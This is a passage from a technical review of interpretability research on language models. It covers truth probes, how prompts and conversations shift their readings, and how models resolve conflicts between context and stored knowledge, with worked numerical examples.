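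A small angle and a relative magnitude near 1 could hide a complete reversal in how the activations represent truth. Suppose the activations for "yes" minus those for "no" are c + t for a true statement and c − t for a false one, where c reflects the instructed answer and t reflects whether that answer is true. If c = (5, 0) and t = (0, 1), a true statement has the vector (5, 1). A passage that completely reverses t changes the vector to (5, −1). The angle between the two vectors is only about 23 degrees, and their relative magnitude is exactly 1. Conversely, a passage that changed only c could produce a large angle.

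Adarsh and colleagues found that probes trained across many statements could tell true answers from false ones, which is some evidence that truth is present in these activations. A probe that read only the instructed answer would score 50% if half of the statements were true. If 80% were false, it could score 80% by treating every "no" as the true answer.

They also pushed activations along the average truth vector. With context in the prompt and the best choice of layer and strength, this made three of the four models switch their answers in every test. This shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but not that it does so because it represents truth. A signal for the instructed answer would also turn "yes" into "no", and the reported rates combine switches from true to false with switches from false to true.

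Researchers could resolve much of this with the existing activations. Averaging the "yes" minus "no" differences over true statements gives c + t, and averaging over false ones gives c − t. Subtracting the second average from the first and halving the result gives t. The angle between t with context and t without it would measure what the truth vector was meant to measure. Until someone reports that angle, the larger shift under contradicting passages is evidence that conflict changes how the model prepares its answer, but not that it changes what the model represents as true.

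### Instructions with no new information

An instruction can alter a truth direction even when it adds no information about the subject. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes to bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France," then fitted new probes to the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". The directions fitted with the question had little in common with those fitted without it, but they were closely aligned with one another across different wordings of the question.

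This doesn't by itself show that the model represents truth differently once it has a question to answer. Very different directions can classify the same statements equally well, as those from logistic regression and the difference of means did, and a small change in the activations could change which one the fitting procedure finds.

A frozen probe gives a fairer test. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on activations recorded without the question, then applied them unchanged to activations recorded with it. Performance on arithmetic dropped sharply in the layers where the probes had first worked. Performance on simple statements about cities, and on their negations, dropped in only a few layers and then recovered. This is compatible with *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, where changing from plain text to chat format left the direction for simple facts intact and moved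 only its offset. For simple facts, instructions seem to change the direction found by refitting a probe more than they change the readings of an existing probe.

The extra words alone don't explain the change. When Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with "Green table running bright." but kept "Answer:" at the end, truth became readable at much the same layers as with no prompt. A neutral instruction to read the sentence did change the pattern across layers, but unlike the question, it didn't help probes generalize to a different kind of statement. In Llama-3.1-8B, asking whether a statement was correct allowed probes trained on arithmetic to classify simple city statements almost perfectly. In the Gemma models, probes trained on counting tasks improved instead.

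The prescribed answer could also explain this result. After "Is the following correct?" the model's next word is a verdict, and a probe at that position may be reading that upcoming verdict, which matches the truth on easy statements. In one wording, the question was whether the model was able to evaluate the statement, so "yes" was a sensible reply even if the statement was false. The probes for that wording still aligned with the others, which is weak evidence against this explanation. Asking for the opposite verdict would be a stronger test.

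Poulis and colleagues also found that probes were almost perfect on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France" when the list had two cities, but their AUROC fell to about 0.75 once it had three or more. If a premise bears on a statement only through several steps of reasoning, the model may not have worked out the result in a form that a linear probe can read. An unchanged score would then look like evidence that the model favors its memory over the premise, when it had only failed to make the inference.

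Instructions can also reduce a premise's effect on the probe's reading. Slocum and colleagues repeated their probe test with a system prompt that told the model it had been trained on false facts and encouraged it to scrutinise its beliefs. The probe's tendency to classify falsehoods as true fell more for those supplied in the prompt than for those implanted by training on documents. The false claims were the same in both versions of the test, so a score taken under one instruction may not hold under another.

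## How the reading changes over a conversation

A conversation adds claims and instructions to the prompt, some of which appear as the model's own words. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a truth probe in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Within a few turns, the probe could switch from scoring the true answers on a topic higher to scoring the false ones higher, while its readings on unrelated facts changed little.

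All their questions have yes-or-no answers. A language model wrote questions on each topic, then rewrote each one to reverse the correct answer, so "yes" was right as often as "no". Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", should have the same answer in any conversation. Topic questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), are about the subject of the conversation.

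To take a reading, the experimenters add a question to the conversation as a user turn, followed by "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and record the activations at the answer token. They do this with both answers, so the probe scores the right one and the wrong one regardless of which the model would have given. The probe is a logistic regression trained only on generic questions.

### The margin score

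Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, before any squeezing into the range from 0 to 1. If a⁺ is the true answer and a⁻ the false one,

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where the sum runs over all the questions. Suppose that the true answers to two questions score 3 and 1, and the false ones −2 and −1. The margin is 5 + 2 = 7. If a conversation changes the true answers' scores to −1 and 2 and the false ones' to 2 and 1, the margin becomes −3 + 1 = −2. The probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly, so a negative margin doesn't mean that every question has reversed.

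Subtracting the two scores removes any shift that affects both answers equally. Balancing the questions removes the effect of a preference for "yes". If a conversation raises every "Yes" score by 10, the margin rises by 10 on questions whose true answer is yes and falls by 10 on the others, so these changes cancel across the set.

### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues began with a prompt in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of each real answer. The model's scripted reply follows the rule by denying that it is opposite day. Two examples follow, and in one the model agrees that the Earth is larger than the Sun.

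A probe fitted without any preceding text separated true from false answers less well after the announcement, and ranked false answers above true ones after the examples. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. Both results held for another model, Qwen3 14B.

The probe might have been tracking the prescribed answer, which normally matches the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted it on generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling the answers by truth in both cases. The prescribed answer is true without the prompt and false with it, so no weighted sum of "this is the prescribed answer" and "it is opposite day" can match the labels, and the refitted probe has to use something else.

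But the refit covers only one way the true answer can differ from the answer the prompt favours. Neither training prompt contains a claim about the question being tested, so no training example would teach the probe to ignore such claims.

### Consciousness and chakras

The experimenters applied the refitted probe to Gemma as it read two conversations it had not written. One was part of a published exchange with another model about whether that model was conscious. In the other, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras, supposed energy centres in the body, and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin on topic questions went from positive to negative, while the margin on generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way.

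| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result. Nobody has settled whether a language model has subjective experiences, so the "true" label on some of the consciousness questions is a convention.

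The readings changed in much the same way when the experimenters repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, so the reversal doesn't depend on a script written by someone else. The pattern was fairly stable across layers from around layer 24, where truth first became readable. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker version, and the 4-billion one showed little change, perhaps because it uses context less. The results from Qwen3 14B were uninformative because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

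Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, did no better. After a conversation, its probes often fell below chance on the topic questions, and sometimes on generic questions too.

A reversed margin could mean that the conversation has overridden the model's stored answer. The activations could instead represent what is true for the role the model is playing, or the probe may never have measured truth.

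### Was the stored answer overridden?

Later text can quickly undo much of a conversation's effect on the activations. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The readings swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. In another test, they added one exchange to the chakras conversation. The user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. The topic margin moved substantially back towards the true answers but didn't become positive.

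These results are evidence against a lasting loss of the stored answer, but they are compatible with a temporary override. The stored answer might be missing from the activations while the model responds as a believer in chakras, and return once the model starts to criticise itself.

To find out, an experimenter could fit a new probe on activations recorded after the conversation, with the true answers as labels. The training set would need both chakra questions and generic questions from the same point in the conversation. Gemma got all the chakra questions wrong, so a probe trained only on those could succeed by reading the answer the model favours and reversing it. Reversal would fail on most of the generic questions, because Gemma still gets most of them right. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, training on both kinds of trial recovered a fact that a narrower probe had ranked backwards.

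### Truth for a role

Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that the model is playing a role and its representations adapt to fit. This would explain why the readings change with the speaker, and why a replayed script changes them about as much as a live conversation. The results with fiction also fit this view. When the user asked for a story and the model supplied one about a civilisation inside the Sun, the readings hardly changed. A story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious changed them somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did.

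The stories show that mentioning a topic is not enough to reverse the probe's reading. But they don't isolate the effect of the role, because a story also presents its claims as fiction. That alone would prevent a reversal if the probe tracked whatever the prompt presents as fact.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers a separate way to measure a model's role. The axis runs from the model's average activation when playing other characters to its average activation as an ordinary assistant. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, three models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. A role that depends so heavily on the latest message could change quickly enough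 to explain the swings in the argument.

Nobody has yet reported whether movement along this axis causes the truth reading to reverse. *The Assistant Axis* includes a method that could test it, called activation capping, which stops activations from falling below a chosen value τ on the axis. If v is the axis and h is the activation vector, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

The formula changes nothing when h·v is above τ and raises it to τ when it is below (assuming v has length 1). If leaving the assistant role causes the reversal, capping should reduce it.

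*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* provides the best evidence against the role-playing explanation. It had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and archetypes, and for each one compared false statements that people of the period believed with false statements that the character would have rejected. One of the beliefs for Charles Darwin was "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". When given a prompt describing the character, the model took on the identity in every test. Yet the probe scored the period's false beliefs only slightly, though consistently, higher than the other falsehoods.

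The method could detect larger changes. In a version of the model trained on bad medical advice, the scores of false statements that denied atrocities or endorsed the people behind them moved 28% of the way from the average false score to the average true one. The position of the statements does not seem to explain the different results either. The statements appeared in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's answers, but scoring the statements in the model's turn made no significant difference.

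A more plausible explanation is that the character prompts and the chakras conversation supplied different information. The Darwin prompt gave the model a role but made no claim about the aether, while the chakras conversation was full of claims about chakras. A probe that tracks sincere claims in the context would therefore reverse in the chakras conversation and hold steady under the Darwin prompt. Slocum and colleagues had already found that a system prompt asserting a falsehood could make a probe score it as true. Running the same character prompts with and without the character's stated beliefs would show how much the role itself affects the probe's scores.

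### Something other than truth

The opposite-day refit rules out a probe that reads only the prescribed answer. The probe might still be tracking the answer the model would give in the conversation. The topic answers and the topic readings reversed together, so those results can't show whether it is. There is some evidence that the readings can change without the answers, because the added self-criticism lowered the margin on generic questions while the model's accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%.

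Steering experiments show that a direction's effect on the output can also depend on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a second direction, separate from the truth probe's, at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was yes. With no conversation, pushing activations along this direction made Gemma more likely to say yes. After the chakras conversation, the same push made Gemma more likely to say no, but the consciousness conversation caused no such reversal. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that steering the second direction doesn't test whether the probe's direction affects the answers.

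### Why earlier falsehoods could affect the signal

The small model that Ravfogel and colleagues trained shows how a truth signal can come to depend on earlier text. It learns from sequences of two facts, such as France's capital followed by Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both facts are correct, and otherwise both are random. Checking the first fact therefore helps to predict the second. If there are A possible answers, a model that doesn't check should give the correct second answer a probability of

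ρ + (1 − ρ)/A

With ρ = 0.8 and 100 answers, this is 0.802. A model that does check can give it a probability of about 0.998 after a true first fact and 0.01 after a false one. When A is very large, the average improvement in predicting the second answer approaches

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is 0.72 bits when ρ = 0.8 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when ρ = 0.5.

The trained model does this check by comparing its stored answer for the first fact with the one in the text. When they match, parts of the activation cancel out and leave a shorter vector. A later step rescales every vector to the same length, which enlarges what remains, including the model's stored answer for the second fact. The model therefore relies more on its memory after a true statement than after a false one. Once the second subject has appeared, but before its answer has, a probe can use this signal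 to read the reliability of the earlier text.

The explanation assumes that falsehoods also cluster in natural text, but the evidence for this is indirect. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an event happened, so an accurate report that an attack did not take place can count as false.

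A more convincing test had Llama-3-8B complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, which would lower a probability of 60% to about 13%. Adding the difference-of-means direction tended to raise the correct answer's probability, even after false sentences. The truth direction therefore seems to influence how much the model relies on its stored facts.

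This account can't explain the chakras conversation by itself. A single signal for unreliable text should weaken the model's answers on every subject, but accuracy on general facts stayed at 95.0% while accuracy on chakras fell to zero. In the small model, a false statement makes the next prediction less certain, but the most likely wrong answer, the one stored for the first fact, only ties with the correct one. To produce the selective reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found, a model would have to infer something more specific, such as that the speaker is wrong about chakras but right about physics.

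### How evidence adds up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a formula for this kind of inference. They treat each example in the prompt as evidence for a concept, such as a particular personality. After N consistent examples, the log odds that the model follows the concept are

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

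Here b measures how strongly the model favours the concept at the start, and γ is the weight of the evidence. A positive α makes each extra example count for less. In the last term, m is the strength of the steering and a is its effect.

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. The model has a 2% chance of following the concept before it sees any examples, 12% after four, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds would reduce the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to nine.

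Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using up to 128 example exchanges in which the model answered as someone with a trait such as narcissism or psychopathy. The formula's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. A model's answers can therefore stay nearly constant for several turns and then change quickly, so a reading taken early in a conversation may predict later ones poorly.

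However, "belief" in this work means the probability of an answer, not a probe's score. All the examples also pointed the same way, and the formula doesn't depend on their order. In the argument about consciousness, the prompt contained both sides' claims, and the readings depended on who was speaking.

Larger models also change their answers as context builds up. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a task. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate, and 72.7% when another model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading long texts with a political leaning. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its positions after doing its own online research.

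The shifts remained when Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most relevant to each question, so they attributed the effect mainly to the broader framing of the text. Their figures suggest that the relevant sentences can also produce a shift on their own. With conservative texts, Grok 4 showed a 90.0% shift both when the 200 most relevant sentences were missing and when it read only those sentences.

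It is hard to say what a truth probe should do in these cases, because many of the questions have no agreed true answer. Geng and colleagues also measured only the models' responses and actions, and left internal representations to later work.

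## What happens inside a model when context contradicts memory

Conversations mix claims with roles and instructions, so it is hard to tell which of them changed a probe's reading. Experiments on knowledge conflicts simplify this by using one question with two answers, one stored in the model's weights and one written in the prompt. Researchers can track both answers through the layers and check whether the stored answer is still readable when the model gives the one from the prompt.

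### Building a conflict

To create a conflict, the experimenter first asks a question with no passage and records the model's answer. The experimenter then writes or edits a passage to support a rival answer and asks again with the passage in the prompt. The model may give its stored answer, the passage's answer or neither. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) use two passages for each question, one supporting the model's own answer and one supporting the rival. This lets them compare a prompt that contains a conflict with a similar one that doesn't.

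The first step matters because a passage can't contradict an answer the model never had. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) kept only sentences that the model completed correctly without help. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) counted whatever the model answered as its memory, even if it was wrong. For example, Llama-3-8B's stored answer for the capital of Harney County was "Oregon", which is a state.

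Two methods of creating the contradictory passage have been influential. Longpre and colleagues (2021) took a document that contained the right answer and replaced each mention of that answer with another name, as *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes. In an article about Australia's capital, this would change "Canberra" to "Sydney", but the rest of the text would still describe Canberra. Xie and colleagues, who built the ConflictQA dataset, instead elicited a model's stored answer and created new evidence against it, so the whole passage fitted the rival answer.

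The results seemed to contradict each other. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models ignored the edited documents about 47% of the time but accepted the newly written ones about 96%of the time. But when Xie and colleagues supplied evidence for both answers, models tended to keep the stored one.

### What decides which answer wins

Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the passages, since a document with one name swapped may still contain clues to the original name. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not vary passage quality in the experiments, which tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films and books. Each question came with a one-sentence document that named a wrong director or author. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

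| Model | Document alone | After answering first, obscure facts | After answering first, famous facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

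In the two middle columns, the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. The models now followed the document less often on famous facts than on obscure ones, though the difference was slight in Gemini. How the earlier answer was presented also mattered. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time when the user merely told it what it had answered, but 84.0% of the time when the answer appeared in its own earlier turn.

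That earlier turn complicates the comparison because it puts the stored answer into the context too, so the model chooses between two answers in its prompt, one of which also matches its memory. The difference between famous and obscure facts still suggests that memory has an effect, since the format was the same for both. But with no document the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the "stored" answers to obscure questions were probably guesses, which are easier to override.

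Jeripity Venkata separates the strength of a memory from its uniqueness. Strength is how often the fact appeared in training, estimated from Wikipedia page views. Uniqueness is whether the training text gave one consistent version of the fact, estimated from how rarely people edited its entry in Wikidata, a public database. The two estimates were uncorrelated, and only strength predicted whether the model would stick with its memory when the document contradicted it.

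Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports a different result from DynamicQA, a dataset that includes facts that change over time or depend on viewpoint. Documents changed the models' answers about fixed facts more easily than those about changeable ones, and a fact's changeability predicted resistance to the documents better than its popularity did. This is surprising, because one would expect conflicting training text to make an answer easier to change. Jeripity Venkata's test may have missed the effect because films rarely change director, and because it counted edits to a person's whole entry rather than to the fact in question.

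A model can fall back on memory when the rival answer is implausible, but also when it is close in meaning to the stored one. Some of the documents that Llama 4 Maverick rejected were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) used this effect to build the test sets for *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*. They replaced "Seattle" with "New York" when they wanted the model to follow the passage, and with a punctuation mark when they wanted it to use memory. Ortu and colleagues, however, found that models returned to the stored word more often when the rival was similar in meaning. All their rivals were at least the right kind of word, so a model may reject nonsense but also confuse close alternatives.

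Instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. When told to use their own knowledge, the three closed models followed it at most 12% of the time. *Task Matters*, by Sun, Bai and Dredze, also holds the underlying knowledge constant and varies how much of it the task requires. Instructions do not always make a model keep its stored answer, though. Jeripity Venkata cites a finding from *Task Matters* that a plausible contradicting passage cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on tasks that called for stored knowledge.

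*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that models suppress stored knowledge even when the supplied passage is irrelevant. Conflict experiments therefore need irrelevant passages as a baseline, as tests of premises do. Augenstein adds that artificial datasets exaggerate how much conflicts matter, because text retrieved for real questions rarely contradicts what a model has stored.

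### Recall and copying

Dividing each layer into two parts makes it easier to follow the two answers inside a model. The attention part has several attention heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own pattern. The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. Earlier research had linked feed-forward layers to stored facts and certain attention heads to copying, and Ortu and colleagues studied what happens when a stored fact conflicts with the text being copied.

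Researchers gave GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Memory supports "Apple" and the context supports "Google". The model's final step turns a vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next word. The researchers applied this step to the activations at earlier layers to see which answer was ahead, a method called the logit lens.

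The stored answer, "Apple", first shows up at the word "iPhone", where the first feed-forward layer raised the stored answer's average score from 0.9 to 1.93 in the prompt's second sentence. The context's answer, "Google", is most readable at the word "Google" itself. In later layers, attention heads carry information about both answers to the end of the prompt, the position that determines the next word. "Google" pulls ahead after the fifth layer, and the context's answer finished ahead of the stored one in 96% of the 10,000 test prompts.

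Two attention heads in layer 9 accounted for 65% of that layer's push towards the context's answer, "Google". Two others, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, accounted for about 70% of all the opposition to it. These two attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its score, so they helped the stored answer, "Apple", without retrieving it from the word "iPhone".

Basu and colleagues looked for the components responsible for answers from the passage and answers from memory in three larger models, including Llama-3-8B. They ran the model on a corrupted version of the prompt, copied selected activations from that run into a normal one, and measured how far the original answer's probability fell. They could disrupt answers from the passage by replacing the activations of about 10 attention heads, but needed more than 30 for answers from memory. Feed-forward layers mattered more for memory than for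 context. This fits the earlier picture that a model copies an answer from one place in the prompt but assembles a stored one from many parts of its weights.

The two sets of components hardly overlapped, but Basu and colleagues used different kinds of prompts to identify them. The prompts for the context components used sensible rival answers such as "New York", while those for the memory components used rivals such as punctuation marks. Some of the difference between the sets may therefore come from how the model processes a nonsensical passage.

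Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed that models have "memory heads" and "context heads", each promoting one kind of answer. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed components one at a time under three conditions. Removing almost any component made the stored answer less likely when there was no conflict, and more likely when a coherent passage contradicted that answer. The effects were mixed when the conflict was a simple substitution. The same head can therefore support the stored answer in one prompt and suppress it in another. Some influential heads also contribute to both answers at once, so the labels "memory head" and "context head" describe what a head mostly did in a particular test.

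### Switching the answer

Interventions provide stronger evidence than observation, because they show that a component affects the answer. Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two opposing heads' attention to the rival word by five. In GPT-2, this changed two of the 33,264 numbers in the attention patterns and raised the share of prompts on which the stored answer won from 4% to 50%. Changing three numbers in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%.

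The shares of 96% and 4% add up to 100%, so the count apparently compares only the two answers. If so, lowering the score of "Google" below that of "Apple" would count as a win for memory even if the model's most likely next word was something else.

Other attempts to control the answer through attention heads have had mixed results. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick ran a similar study using capital cities in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). According to Ortu and colleagues, Yu's team found more heads that promote the stored answer but struggled to increase factual answers by strengthening attention. Jin and colleagues had more success by switching heads off. When models had answered from memory, Basu and colleagues got them to use the passage's answer 92% of the time by strengthening attention to it, and 68% of the time by disabling important feed-forward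 layers.

These interventions act on the answers themselves. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for what controls whether the model answers from context or from memory. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of prompts with the same false statement and the same question, such as "The capital of France is London" and "What is the capital of France?" In one prompt, the instruction was to use only the context, and in the other it was to ignore the context. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered "London" to the first prompt and "Paris" to the second.

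Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 from one prompt to the other was enough to switch the answer. Yet when the model answered from the context, the context's answer remained improbable until after layer 24 of 32. Minder and colleagues infer that the middle layers record which source to use, and that later layers then load the answer from that source.

They next searched for a single direction in layer 16 that held this choice. If h is the activation and u is the direction (with length 1), the method removes whatever h has along u and puts a chosen amount c in its place:

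new activation = h − (u·h)u + cu

With u = (0, 1) and h = (3, 4), setting c to 6 gives (3, 6) and setting it to −6 gives (3, −6). Minder and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and set c to 6 for context and −6 for memory. The model gave both required answers on 83% of items, compared with 95% when it had the written instructions. The same direction also worked on a version of the model without the special training, which got 73% of items right. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

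This direction controls whether the answer comes from the context or the model's memory. Either source can be right, so it is not a truth direction. Minder and colleagues found it by contrasting two instructions, so it may also represent which source the prompt tells the model to use. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that some heads specialise in reading instructions and others in retrieving information from the context, so a model could represent the source it is told to use separately from the source it actually uses.

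A single number also can't separate a model's reliance on context from its reliance on memory. If a high value means context and a low value means memory, a middle value could mean that the model relies heavily on both or on neither. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) therefore uses two dimensions, one for each source, so both contributions can be high at once.

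Tighidet and colleagues found a much smaller influence from entropy neurons, units in the last feed-forward layer that affect how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words while hardly changing their order. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons reduce copying from the context. Tighidet and colleagues disabled them by fixing each at its average value, then checked whether the source of the answer changed. In Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, disabling 12 neurons changed the source in 1.0% of cases, more than disabling almost any of 100 random sets of the same size did. In the other four models, the source changed in 0.1% to 0.5% of cases.

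Most of the change in Phi-1.5 did not involve the stored answer. The model switched to the context's answer on 2.5% of prompts where it had given neither that answer nor the stored one, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Only 0.4% of stored answers switched to the context's, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. In Llama-3-8B, stored answers switched to the context's slightly less often than with random neurons. Entropy neurons seem to reduce copying from the context a little, but they do not explain how a model chooses between memory and context.

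### Does the stored answer remain readable?

When GPT-2 favours the context's answer, "Google", the score for the stored answer, "Apple", rises too. Ortu and colleagues found that both answers' average scores at the end of the prompt rose through the layers, from below 1 to around 15. If the context had erased the stored answer, its score would probably have stayed low or dropped.

A high score for "Apple" doesn't prove that the model has recalled who made the iPhone. Any technology company is a reasonable next word after "iPhone was developed by", especially when the prompt has just mentioned Google. A better measure would compare "Apple" with names that neither memory nor context supports, such as "Intel". Suppose the scores in the Canberra example were 14 for Sydney, 11 for Canberra, 7 for Melbourne and 6 for Perth. Canberra's lead of 4 over Melbourne would be the evidence for recall,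 since the model could score Canberra at 11 just because it is an Australian city.

Zhao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Llama-3-8B's activations at the end of the prompt to distinguish passages that contradicted the model's memory from passages that supported it. Accuracy was at chance in the early layers and peaked at about 90% around layer 14. A separate classifier, which predicted whether the model would answer from memory or from the passage, performed best at layer 16. This order suggests that the model represents the conflict before it selects a source.

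Activations reflect a real conflict only if something in them depends on the stored answer. But the main dataset used swapped names, so the classifier might instead have detected that the name didn't fit the rest of the passage. The poor results in early layers are evidence against a clue in individual words, but not against this kind of mismatch. One control would be to repeat the test on questions the model can't answer without a passage. If the classifier still did well on those, it would not be detecting a conflict with the model's memory.

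The classifier also doesn't show whether the model remembers Canberra or Melbourne, only that the passage contradicts what it remembers. The 90% covers all prompts with a contradicting passage, including those on which the model kept its stored answer, so it doesn't show how well the conflict can be detected when the model follows the passage. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) reports that the conflict signal weakens in later layers, where the chosen answer becomes dominant.

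*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* searches most directly for both answers, using a probe that can look for any chosen name in a model's activations. When memory and context conflicted, information from both kept a "residual presence across layers". When they agreed, the information built up from layer to layer. Separate sets of attention heads carried information from memory and from context. These results support the view that both answers coexist in the model, but the probe adds trainable parameters to process the chosen name, so some of the recall might happen in the probe. As with Hewitt and Liang's random labels, success with a flexible probe is weaker evidence about the activations than success with a simple one.

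An answer in the context also leaves a trace inside the model when the model answers from memory instead. Basu and colleagues found that in such cases, an attention head that normally indicates where in the passage an answer came from still attended strongly to the passage's conflicting answer. But a head that attends to a word doesn't necessarily raise that word's score. For example, the two opposing heads in GPT-2 attended to "Google" and lowered its score.

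Minder and colleagues' results are the main evidence on the other side. If late layers load only the answer that the middle layers have selected, then when the model follows the context, its stored answer may never reach the end of the prompt. A probe there would miss the stored answer even though nothing had erased it. Steering the model by setting the direction to −6 at layer 16 made it answer "Paris" despite the false statement. This shows that the remaining layers could still retrieve the stored answer, but it doesn't show that the answer was already present at the end of the prompt.

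A low score for the stored answer in the last layer would not show that a contradicting passage lowered it, either. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that the final layer suppresses correct predictions even in ordinary recall, when no passage contradicts them.

### Overwriting, coexistence or response change

The strongest form of overwriting, the first of the three hypotheses about a misled model, is hard to defend. If the document removed every trace of Canberra from the activations, the model could not detect the contradiction, and classifiers would not find both answers across the layers. But the late layers at the end of the prompt may still lack the stored answer. Minder and colleagues' account suggests a reason. The model has to retrieve its stored answer again for each prompt, and a document may stop it from doing so.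 The misled witness's case is not quite the same, because the witness already had a memory of the sign before reading about a different one.

The evidence best supports coexistence, at least in the middle layers, though it is stronger for traces of both sources than for two complete answers. Coexistence is also compatible with the selection of one source at a late stage. For example, information about Canberra could be present at the word "Australia" and contribute to a conflict signal in the middle layers, but never reach the position from which the model writes "Sydney".

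Response change requires the model to treat Canberra as the true answer while giving Sydney. The presence of Canberra alone doesn't establish this, and none of these experiments measured it. It is a natural interpretation for the prompts that say "Redefine" or "Only listen to the context", because those instructions apply whether or not the answer is true. The best support comes from Sutradhar and Roger, who found words for falsehood in a model's activations when it went along with a false fact in its prompt. Jeripity Venkata found that models can give the stored answer with the document still in the context. The three closed models did so most often when told to use their own knowledge, but that instruction might itself have caused the retrieval.

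An experimenter could test for overwriting with two versions of a model, one that has stored Canberra and one trained on synthetic documents to store Melbourne. Both would read the document naming Sydney, and the experimenter would keep only the cases in which both answered "Sydney". A method that recovers the stored answer should favour Canberra in the first model and Melbourne in the second. The prompt and reply could not explain this difference, because they are the same for both models. A truth probe's scores for both cities would then help distinguish coexistence from response change.

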